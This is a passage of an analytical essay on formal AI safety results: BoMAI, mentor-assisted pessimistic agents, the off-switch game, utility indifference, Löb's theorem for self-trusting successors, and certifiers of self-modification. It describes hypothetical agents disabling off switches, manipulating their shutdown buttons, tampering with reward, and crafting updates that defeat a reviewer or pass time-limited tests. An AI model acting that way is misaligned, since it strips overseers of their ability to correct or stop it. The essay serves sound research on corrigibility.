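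BoMAI still has to learn that this is its situation, and the evidence is ambiguous. The hypotheses "my reward is what the operator types" and "my reward is what a certain memory cell contains" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the cell. If BoMAI believed the second, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise world models for the memory they use to predict events within an episode. Each extra cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β below 1. If β is one half, needing 100 extra cells divides a model's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. They then assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, they proved that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI ends up planning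 only with models that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world. They found that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which is suggestive but far from enough to establish the assumption.

Under this design, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and BoMAI still eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The probability that BoMAI calls on the mentor falls towards zero, and the sum of its squares over all episodes is finite. BoMAI could still call on the mentor infinitely many times, as would happen if the probability were 1/i in episode i.

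The safety theorem guarantees only that BoMAI is safe from some episode onwards. It sets no limit on how late that episode comes, so it doesn't rule out any behaviour in the first million episodes. Lowering β may even delay the safe period, because the penalty also reduces the true model's starting weight relative to simpler models. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it understands the world well enough to make dangerous plans. That seems plausible, but their argument for it is informal.

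### A pessimist with a mentor

It would be better to prove that a general agent learns quickly enough to avoid serious mistakes. This is impossible in general environments because of traps, which are irreversible mistakes. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to reward for ever and the right door to none, and in another the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent tries first, it loses all future reward in one of these worlds.

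An agent can avoid traps if someone who knows about them can help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can ask a mentor to choose its next action. When it chooses for itself, the agent considers its most probable world models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches β (a different β from BoMAI's), and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. It asks the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when the worst case is zero reward whatever the agent does.

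The main theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. For any event E that has never happened, such as a particular disaster, one of the agent's models matches the true environment exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. Before then, every observation is as likely under this model as under the true one. So if β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. Either another action looks better or the mentor takes over. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

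The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the starting weight of the model in which E ends all reward. If w is one in a million, then β = 0.99999999 keeps the risk below 1 per cent. A model of anything like the real world would start with a vastly smaller weight. If weights halve with every bit of program and the program has 1,000 bits, β has to be within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that evidence raises the weight of the true environment. This helps, but it doesn't change the ratio between that weight and the weight of the disaster model.

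The protection also ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused it. And because the theorem applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, an agent cautious enough to avoid new kinds of disaster will also hesitate over new cures. Still, the agent does more than copy its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin and heads gives twice the reward of tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

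*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a successor to this work, gives rates for how much help such an agent needs. The agent believes that a very large loss is possible, though it has never experienced one. It can't rule out that a new event will bring this loss for ever, so its estimate of future reward drops as it approaches something new. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. These safety handovers happen only a constant number of times. The expected number of exploratory steps led by a mentor in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, that is 1 per cent of the first million steps and 0.1 per cent of the first billion. These rates are much more informative than a limit, though one of the main bounds still depends on the starting weight of the true environment.

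### The off-switch game

A mentor can't help if the agent refuses to be corrected, as Everitt's realistic agent would. Other researchers have looked for agents that provably accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot can have a positive reason to accept being switched off if it wants what its owner wants but is unsure what that is.

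Suppose a garden robot is 60 per cent sure that its owner wants a tree gone. Felling it is worth 10 to the owner if so and −10 if not. The robot has three options:

- It can disable its off switch and fell the tree, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. An owner who always decides correctly will let it continue only if the tree should go, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

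Waiting scores 4 points more than the next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owner is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats felling the tree at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot were 99 per cent sure, q would have to be above 0.99. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot accepts correction only from people who are more reliable than its own judgement. This is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is confident and wrong will make the same calculation.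 Designers can't solve this simply by making the robot very unsure, because that makes it less useful.

Later work generalised the analysis. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot see different things. Giving the human more information can then make the robot less likely to wait, because asking itself conveys information.

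The original game also assumes that the robot can learn what the owner wants only from the owner's decision. If it had another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Uncertainty within a badly framed goal doesn't make an agent doubt the framing. For example, an AI that is supposed to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it would want to learn whether stimulants or opiates work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

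### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses a button, but gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press. The function should also ensure that any agents it builds shut down when the button is pressed, and otherwise leave the agent pursuing its normal goal.

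Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, an approach that goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. A clever AI would try to seize the detonator, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened. Soares and colleagues build this indifference into the utility function by adding utility if someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent expects 10 from normal operation and 2 from shutting down, they add 8, so it expects 10 either way. They proved that such an agent shuts down when told to, and that it won't sacrifice any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

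The same payment causes the method to fail. Suppose the agent can write control software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown function would save effort worth 0.01. If someone then pressed the button, the machines would keep running, and the shutdown score would fall from 2 to −100. But the payment would rise to 110.01, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves the function out to gain the 0.01. The agent won't give up anything to make sure its machines can be shut down, however large the harm.

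The second failure is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so "expected utility if nobody presses the button" becomes 10, and the payment guarantees the agent the same amount if the arm does press the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people press it.

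Soares and colleagues thought that better counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder, because an agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the shutdown button has no reason to use resources to stay easy to shut down.

Some later constructions do better in theory. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions and a sixth, but also gives a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal of a certain basic kind can be changed so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, with no loss of performance if one further condition holds. These results make it hard to argue that corrigibility is mathematically impossible. They also suggest that part of the remaining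 difficulty is deciding what to require of a corrigible agent.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent should ever cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that it must never do so, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), being shut down is the AI's goal. The AI sits in an inner box inside a stronger outer one, and it presses its own shutdown button as soon as it can escape the inner box. An informal theorem concludes that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI this way. But the theorem assumes most of what anyone would want to know, namely that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is already enough to escape the inner box, that the AI's abilities don't jump past this warning stage, that the AI really pursues the goal, and that people don't carry on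 regardless after a shutdown.

### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with a weighted sum of five terms. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower term can outweigh disobedience.

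For instance, suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval moves the first term from +7 to −7, a loss of 14. Waiting already gives the off-switch term its best value, so the most the agent could gain by acting is 8 from truthfulness, 3 from low impact and 2 from the task, a total of 13. So in a game of one round, the agent always waits for approval.

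Nayebi also allows for a system that has learned these terms imperfectly. The chance of a violation in one round is then at most the error multiplied by a constant that depends on the safety margins. If every irreversible step incurs the full penalty, the constant for these weights is 7/3, so a total error of 0.01 keeps the chance below about 2.4 per cent. This guarantee requires a bound on the learned utility's error over every possible history. A low average error on test data doesn't provide that bound, and learned systems are most likely to be wrong on unfamiliar histories.

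The theorem for many rounds also covers agents that create sub-agents, as long as these inherit the same five terms, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of utility one round later relative to utility now, and B is at least the sum of the top four weights. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights are. Such an agent puts little value on the next round, whereas designers of learning systems often set γ to about 0.99.

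Even then, the bound on violations in Nayebi's multi-round theorem is very loose. It contains a factor that grows as (1/γ) to the power of the number of rounds, which multiplies the error by more than 400 million over ten rounds. The theorem guarantees that people benefit overall only if the worst-case value of the task is at least as high as its maximum. With bounded utility, this condition holds only when every permitted history earns the maximum and there is no error. Nayebi's single-round results are therefore much more useful than the multi-round theorem, which was meant to extend the guarantee to realistic agents.

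Soares and colleagues had already objected to designs of this type, arguing that if an agent has a reason to deceive people, penalising deception will lead it to look for forms of deception that the definition misses. Nayebi's ranking prevents the agent from trading honesty for task success, but only where the formal definition of truthfulness covers the dishonesty. Nayebi accepts that accurate definitions and training data are the remaining problem.

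Nayebi uses the halting argument to show that it is undecidable whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility if an attacker may have altered it in any way. Nayebi states that, for a fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can answer the question efficiently without revealing the agent's code. Doing so efficiently seems to require tolerating rare violations. An agent could draw random truth values and misbehave only if they satisfy a complicated logical formula. A fast check that the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero could then be used to find out whether any values satisfy the formula, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method for this exists. Repeated sampling is fast, but it can rule out only violations that are reasonably common.

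### Assumptions that no physical agent meets

Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable", and the pessimistic agent is no easier to run. They hope that practical systems will one day approximate such designs, as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on minimax, the idealised method of searching every line of play. Although an approximate method can still play chess well, an approximate version of the pessimistic agent may lose its safety guarantee altogether. The agent's safety depends on a model in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. That model has a tiny weight and no direct evidence in its favour, so a program with limited memory would probably discard it early.

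Besides unlimited computing power, the theorems about BoMAI and the pessimist assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. AIXI considers computable environments but is not computable itself, so a world that contained AIXI's own hardware, or a second AIXI, would generally not be among them. Limiting which environments an agent considers doesn't obviously help, because an agent that simulates every world model up to some level of complexity usually needs more computation than any of those models, and its own computer is part of the real world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is part of an effort to rebuild the theory for agents inside the environments they predict.

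## Can an agent prove that its successor will be safe?

An agent can prove that its successor will be safe if it can work out what the successor will do. Everitt's realistic agent kept its goals because it knew exactly what each rewrite would lead to. But people usually want a successor because it will find plans that its maker couldn't, so the maker can't check those plans beforehand. The maker has to rely on the successor's reasoning instead, and a theorem of logic makes that difficult.

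Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors built on the same pattern, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. They said any solution must work when an agent can't predict its successor's actions and has to trust it for more general reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle.

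### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent in the 2013 paper reasons in a formal system F. Before it takes an action b, it must find a proof in F that if it takes b, its goal G will hold. Let G be "the cart never hits the wall". The first agent, A1, is now considering a special action, which is to hand the cart over to a successor, A2, that follows the same rule in the same system. A1 can read A2's program and reason as follows:

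1. If I hand over, A2 will take some action b.
2. A2 takes b only if it has found a proof in F of "if A2 takes b, then G".
3. So F proves "if A2 takes b, then G".
4. So this statement is true, and since A2 does take b, G holds.

Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires the principle that whatever F proves is true. People who trust F accept this, but A1 has to prove it inside F.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "F proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

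if F proves □P → P, then F proves P.

So F can vouch for its own proof of P only when it can already prove P outright.

Löb's theorem has a short proof that uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves □P → P, and add "not P" to F as a new axiom. The larger system then proves that F doesn't prove P. F doesn't prove P exactly when the larger system is consistent, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the larger system is inconsistent, which means that F proves P.

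A longer proof, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out, shows which assumptions the theorem needs. There are three facts about provability:

- (N) If F proves P, then F proves □P.
- (K) F proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- (4) F proves □P → □□P.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, for which F proves L ↔ (□L → P). Gödel's methods supply one. Then F proves each of these lines:

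1. □P → P, by assumption.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from the definition of L with N and K.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 with K.
4. □L → □P, from line 3 with fact 4.
5. □L → P, from lines 4 and 1.
6. L, because line 5 is what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, from line 6 with N.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

For A1, P is "if A2 takes b, then G". To approve A2 by the argument above, A1 needs □P → P for every action b that A2 might take. By Löb's theorem, F must then already prove P for every b, including driving at the wall. F could do that only by proving in advance that A2 will reject each harmful action, which is the work A1 was supposed to leave to A2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

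Designers can't fix this by adding the missing principle as an axiom. If a system's axioms include the claim that everything the system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it can prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent using that system could prove that any action is safe.

An agent can be unable to rely on its successor even when the successor only searches for proofs and never acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for, the machine must still check the proof line by line before acting, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

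### How trust runs out

A1 can trust a system weaker than its own. Let F₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let F₁ be F₀ plus the axiom that whatever F₀ proves is true, let F₂ add the same axiom about F₁, and so on. An agent that uses F₃ can approve a successor that uses F₂, which can approve one that uses F₁, which can approve one that uses F₀. The last agent can't approve a successor this way. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agents must use successively weaker logical theories.

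This problem is manageable when the number of rewrites is fixed. Yudkowsky's million code changes would need a million levels at the start, and every level can still prove everything that F₀ proves, so the last agent would drive the cart as well as F₀ allows. The scheme fails for an agent that is supposed to keep improving itself indefinitely. Starting from one of the infinite levels that logicians have defined doesn't help, because any descent through them also ends after finitely many steps.

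### Changing what counts as permission

Weaver first suggests changing the rule for acting, so that a proof of "F proves P" permits whatever a proof of P permits. The machine can then act on its assistant's report. But the new rule is still too weak, as the earlier example of the cart that searches for a contradiction in F shows. F can prove that, for every step n, F proves "no crash at step n". Either the search has found nothing by step n, which a finite calculation confirms, or it has found a contradiction, in which case F proves everything. Yet F can't prove that the cart never crashes. An agent could therefore know that it can prove each instance and still lack permission to act on the general claim.

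Weaver's fuller solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", which roughly means there is a perfect rational justification for a sentence. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. It has no axiom leading from "P is assertible" to P, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent may act on P or on "P is assertible". Weaver proved that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible. This helps with the assistant problem, but the agent still hasn't proved that its reasoning is sound. The justification for letting it act on assertible claims therefore has to come from the people who trust the original system.

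A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because its maker has to endorse every judgement it might make. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of logical strength. Weaver calls both clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and suspects that avoiding this would require changing the problem.

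In his own version of such a trick, A1 must prove that G is assertible to depth κ₁, which means proving the statement formed by putting "it is assertible that" in front of G κ₁ times. A2 must do the same to depth κ₂, its successor to depth κ₃, and so on, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the sequence never ends. Whatever A2 establishes to depth κ₂, A1 can accept to depth κ₂ + 1, which is κ₁, so A1 can approve A2 even though both use the same formal system.

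No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since a sequence of whole numbers can't keep dropping by one forever. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and any finite set of the equations has a solution, such as κ₁ = 100, κ₂ = 99 and κ₃ = 98. Each agent can therefore trust the next in an endless chain, but none of them proves G, only that G is assertible to some depth that nobody can specify.

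### Logics without Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach proposes two logics in which Löb's theorem can't be derived. He treats □ as knowledge or belief instead of proof. The standard logics for both satisfy N, K and 4, and they lead to contradictions once they also allow self-referential sentences, as he thinks any logic for human-like reasoners must. His two logics drop fact 4, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In the stronger one, the agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know P.

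This doesn't help A1, which cannot drop fact 4. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so any system with enough arithmetic can prove that whenever it proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in that system. Ahrenbach also offers no result about successors.

The logics have a further problem, which follows from an argument Richard Montague published in 1963. They keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Suppose a sentence D is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know D, so D is a theorem. But the agent knows every theorem, so it also knows D, which is a contradiction. Avoiding Löb's theorem is therefore not enough, and an agent that can form such sentences must give up more than fact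 4.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also rewrites itself only after finding a proof, but the proof concerns expected utility instead of a fixed goal. In Hibbard's description, one part of its program acts in the environment while another searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The machine switches when it finds both. Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal".

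The switch is "optimal" only compared with continuing to search. If continuing has an expected reward of 6 and the replacement has 7, the switch counts as optimal even if the search would never have found another program with 9. The theorem also guarantees nothing about behaviour before the first switch, because any program can be in control until then. A proved improvement raises expected reward, so it may make things worse for people if the reward is a bad measure of what they want.

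Löb's theorem also limits the Gödel machine. Before rewriting itself, the machine has to compare its whole future with the rewrite to its whole future without it, and the new program will normally rewrite itself again when it finds further proofs. To show in general that those later rewrites will be improvements, the machine has to infer "it is true" from "F proves it", which A1 couldn't do. It can still approve a rewrite whose benefits it can prove directly, but Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever find one, so it might keep its first program forever.

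### Trust in probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions hasn't asserted that they are all true. To use this idea, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved, such as "this program never crashes". Standard probability theory doesn't provide them, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

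Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to logical sentences. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a contract that pays £1 if the sentence is true. The prices must change over time so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose that sentences of some easily recognised type prove true 20 percentage points more often than their prices imply. A trader could buy one contract on each such sentence for every £10 it has, starting with ten contracts if it has £100. Its money would grow by at least 1 per cent per sentence on average, and more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 sentences. A logical inductor can't let a trader keep profiting like this for ever, so it must eventually correct its prices.

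Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it conditions on later giving a claim a probability above 0.9, the probability it gives the claim now is also roughly 0.9 or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trust is approximate and holds only in the limit.

Those qualifications also weaken the theorem as a safety guarantee. It gives no bound on when the trust becomes accurate, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also concerns the beliefs of one algorithm that keeps running, not the actions of a successor with a different design. Finally, confidence short of certainty brings back the accumulating risks that made Yudkowsky want proofs.

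### A tiling theorem for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement that an agent prove each action safe. Their agents maximise expected utility, and one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them in its later self.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. But an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay after the coin lands heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

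Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. For each observation, the agent chooses the response that looks best according to its original probabilities, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. In 2024, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* reported that the theory still had no known tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues gave several in 2025 and describe them as mathematical sketches.

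In the simplest case, an agent chooses its entire policy at once. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. This is correct but doesn't show much about trust, because the agent makes all its choices in one initial decision and no later self does any reasoning.

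In the other version of the theory, the agent chooses each action separately, and its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it presses green on the other occasion, then green is worth $2 on average and red is worth $4, so it presses red. It would buy a device that forced both presses to be green. A second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption that Demski and colleagues admit is "bold and unjustifiable".

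The third theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones. As a 2026 manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, restates it, the agent has no strict preference for any self-modifying action, given a coherent prior and logical omniscience. (A prior is the agent's original set of probabilities, and a logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.) The argument covers modifications that force a single later choice, and it runs like this:

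1. A self-modifying action is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical from outside, combined with the later choice that the modification forces.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of present action and later choice.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best present action combined with whatever the later self picks by maximising.
4. The agent knows that its later self will maximise, so the best ordinary action already has this value.

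The agent with the buttons wants its device because it doubts that its later self will pick the better pair. An agent that meets the assumptions never has this doubt. The manuscript also shows that if step 3 fails by at most ε, the agent's preference for self-modification is at most ε.

Logical omniscience is a severe restriction. A logically omniscient agent has nothing to gain from a successor that reasons better or, if only outward behaviour counts, from one that uses less compute. Better reasoning and lower compute use are the main reasons to want self-improvement. An agent with "no strict preference" may also modify itself when the options are tied.

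*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to extend the theorem to an agent that learns over many rounds, using probabilities like those of logical induction. If its argument holds, the agent's preference for self-modification tends to zero on average. The agent could still rewrite itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for ever, because those rounds become a vanishing share of the total. One version assumes a form of independence between the agent's choices in different situations. Another makes the agent try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, which would be disastrous in a world with irreversible mistakes. The manuscript does not settle what happens when the successor has its own system of probabilities, as a newly designed successor probably would.

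### Do proofs inherit arbitrary assumptions?

Hibbard thinks the certainty of proof-based agents is an illusion. To prove anything about the outside world, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for its environments and for the reliability of its own memory. He considers these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The objection is sound for claims like "my successor will never hurt anyone". It also applies to the updateless theorems, because somebody has to supply the agent's prior, which *Coherent Care* counts as a real drawback of the theory. But the claim that a successor follows the same decision rule as its maker is about a program, and proving it requires few assumptions about the environment beyond working hardware. Yudkowsky's point about accumulating risks still favours one proof over a million separate estimates,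 though an agent that relies on the proof will keep a badly wrong prior through every rewrite.

Hibbard's second objection is that the Löbian obstacle is an artefact of infinite mathematics. He estimates that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. In a finite domain, an exhaustive check can settle every question. This works well when the domain is small. With 1,000 possible distances and 50 speeds, the cart has 50,000 states, and A1 can check what A2 would do in each without trusting A2's proofs.

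Hibbard accepts that in larger domains agents would have to look for shorter proofs. An agent that relies on its successor's proofs without repeating them needs a reason to think they are correct. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, in work on how programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. So limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself remove the obstacle.

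### Keeping the top level fixed

Designers could also avoid the obstacle by giving the agent a top level that it can never rewrite, such as the cart's filter. The cart's driver can replace itself any number of times without affecting the safety proof, so no driver has to rely on another driver's proofs. Weaver similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

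This seems to me the better engineering choice for a narrow specification, but it doesn't give a general-purpose agent a reason to leave the top level alone. Demski and colleagues want to ensure that an agent has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by editing itself or by manipulating people. An agent that can rent a server and run a new program on it can also build a successor without changing its own top level. To prevent that, the filter would have to detect which actions create a dangerous successor. Like A1, it would then have to assess a program whose plans it can't work out in advance.

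## Can a checker approve every change an agent makes to itself?

No checker that always gives an answer can approve every improvement to an agent and reject every other change. The checker is a separate program that reads each proposed update and approves or rejects it, so the agent doesn't have to trust its successor's reasoning. Many AI systems already work roughly like this, with one model suggesting a code change and a test suite or automated reviewer deciding whether to accept it.

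*The Self-Improvement Problem* treats the current agent as a program p and the proposed replacement as a program q. A score J, which may be impossible to compute, measures how good a program really is. The certifier V reads p and q and always halts, returning 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it. As before, V is sound if it approves only improvements, here meaning J(q) > J(p), and complete if it approves all of them.

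### An update that is good only if rejected

The proof uses a very simple score. J is 1 if a program prints 1 when it runs on the input 0, and otherwise J is 0. Let p be a program that prints 0, so J(p) = 0. The replacement q does this on the input 0:

1. It computes V(p, q), which is the certifier's verdict on q itself.
2. If the verdict is "approve", it prints 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it prints 1.

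For step 1, q needs its own text, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can always be written to have it. Since V always halts, q halts too. If V approves q, q prints 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q prints 1 and is an improvement on p, so V is not complete.

The paper describes this result as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but the proof also constructs the update that defeats the certifier. The proof applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. In the cart example, q could keep the speed at 0 while it runs V, then accelerate into the wall if V approves it and stay still if V rejects it.

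Ordinary updates don't contain a copy of their reviewer. But a model that sees which of its proposals pass can learn to predict the reviewer's decisions, and it can then write updates that get approved without serving the purpose of the review.

### Searching for one good update

A designer might settle for one good update instead of a verdict on every proposal. A searcher gets p and the code of the program that generates proposals, and must return an improvement if the generator offers one.

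This is also impossible in general. Suppose the generator's first proposal is a program that runs the searcher, then prints 0 if the searcher picks that proposal and 1 if it doesn't. Every other proposal is a copy of p. The searcher then either picks the first proposal, which in that case is not an improvement, or misses the only improvement available.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose V tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair with probability at most one third. For each pair, there is a limit to how many coins V can toss, so an ordinary program can try every sequence of tosses of that length and return the majority verdict. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which can't exist. Hiding V's code makes the bad update harder to find, but the update still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

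### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the gate scores programs only on their first T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for generating each one, because it can then run everything. It never returns a proposal that fails to raise this bounded score, and it always finds one that does if one exists within the limits. The self-referring update no longer works, because it would have to run the gate. The gate simulates programs for up to T steps each, so the update would run out of time and score 0.

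The same approach works for agents that interact with an environment if the actions, observations and number of steps are finite, the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and the agent has limited computation per step. It can still take far too much computation, because with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the gate may have to check 10²⁰ histories.

A bounded score can also rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the agent solves five tasks within the limit and fails the other five, so its bounded score has risen to 5 and its true score has fallen to 5. The gate approves every update because each one raises the bounded score, and this can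 happen without anyone trying to trick the gate.

This is a real loss only if late answers are worth something. The problem is clearer for safety properties, since an agent that behaves well for T steps and then drives at the wall passes every T-step test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends an occasional check with a larger time budget. That would expose the losses in the example, but a bad enough agent could still misbehave after the longer limit.

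The paper's theorems on certifiers, searchers and bounded search come with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. The results on randomness and falling scores have only ordinary proofs, but these are short and easy to check by hand.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anyone can tell in advance that a safe agent will still be safe after its next change. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for many such rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the update will change its safety status.

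He concludes from this that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could then have a lasting safety certificate.

This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update leaves it answering no input except possibly 0. The update therefore makes any safe program unsafe, and anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict this immediately. The only hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe.

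Other rules do behave as he describes. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0, and each update makes the new version answer each input n as the old version answered n + 1. The new version is then safe if the old version answers 0 to the input 1. Knowing the old version's answer to 0 doesn't help, and no algorithm can work out the answer to 1 for every program.

The claim that a certifiable system must stop changing is also false. Suppose version n of the cart's agent waits n steps and then follows the stopping-distance rule. Every version behaves differently from the one before, the changes never end, and a single proof by induction shows that all of them are safe. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies only if the update rule makes some safe program unsafe, but that program may never appear in this sequence. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the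 rule to a small set of permitted changes. He counts this as giving up generality, but he defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction, so his conclusion is partly true by definition.

### Who checks the supervisor?

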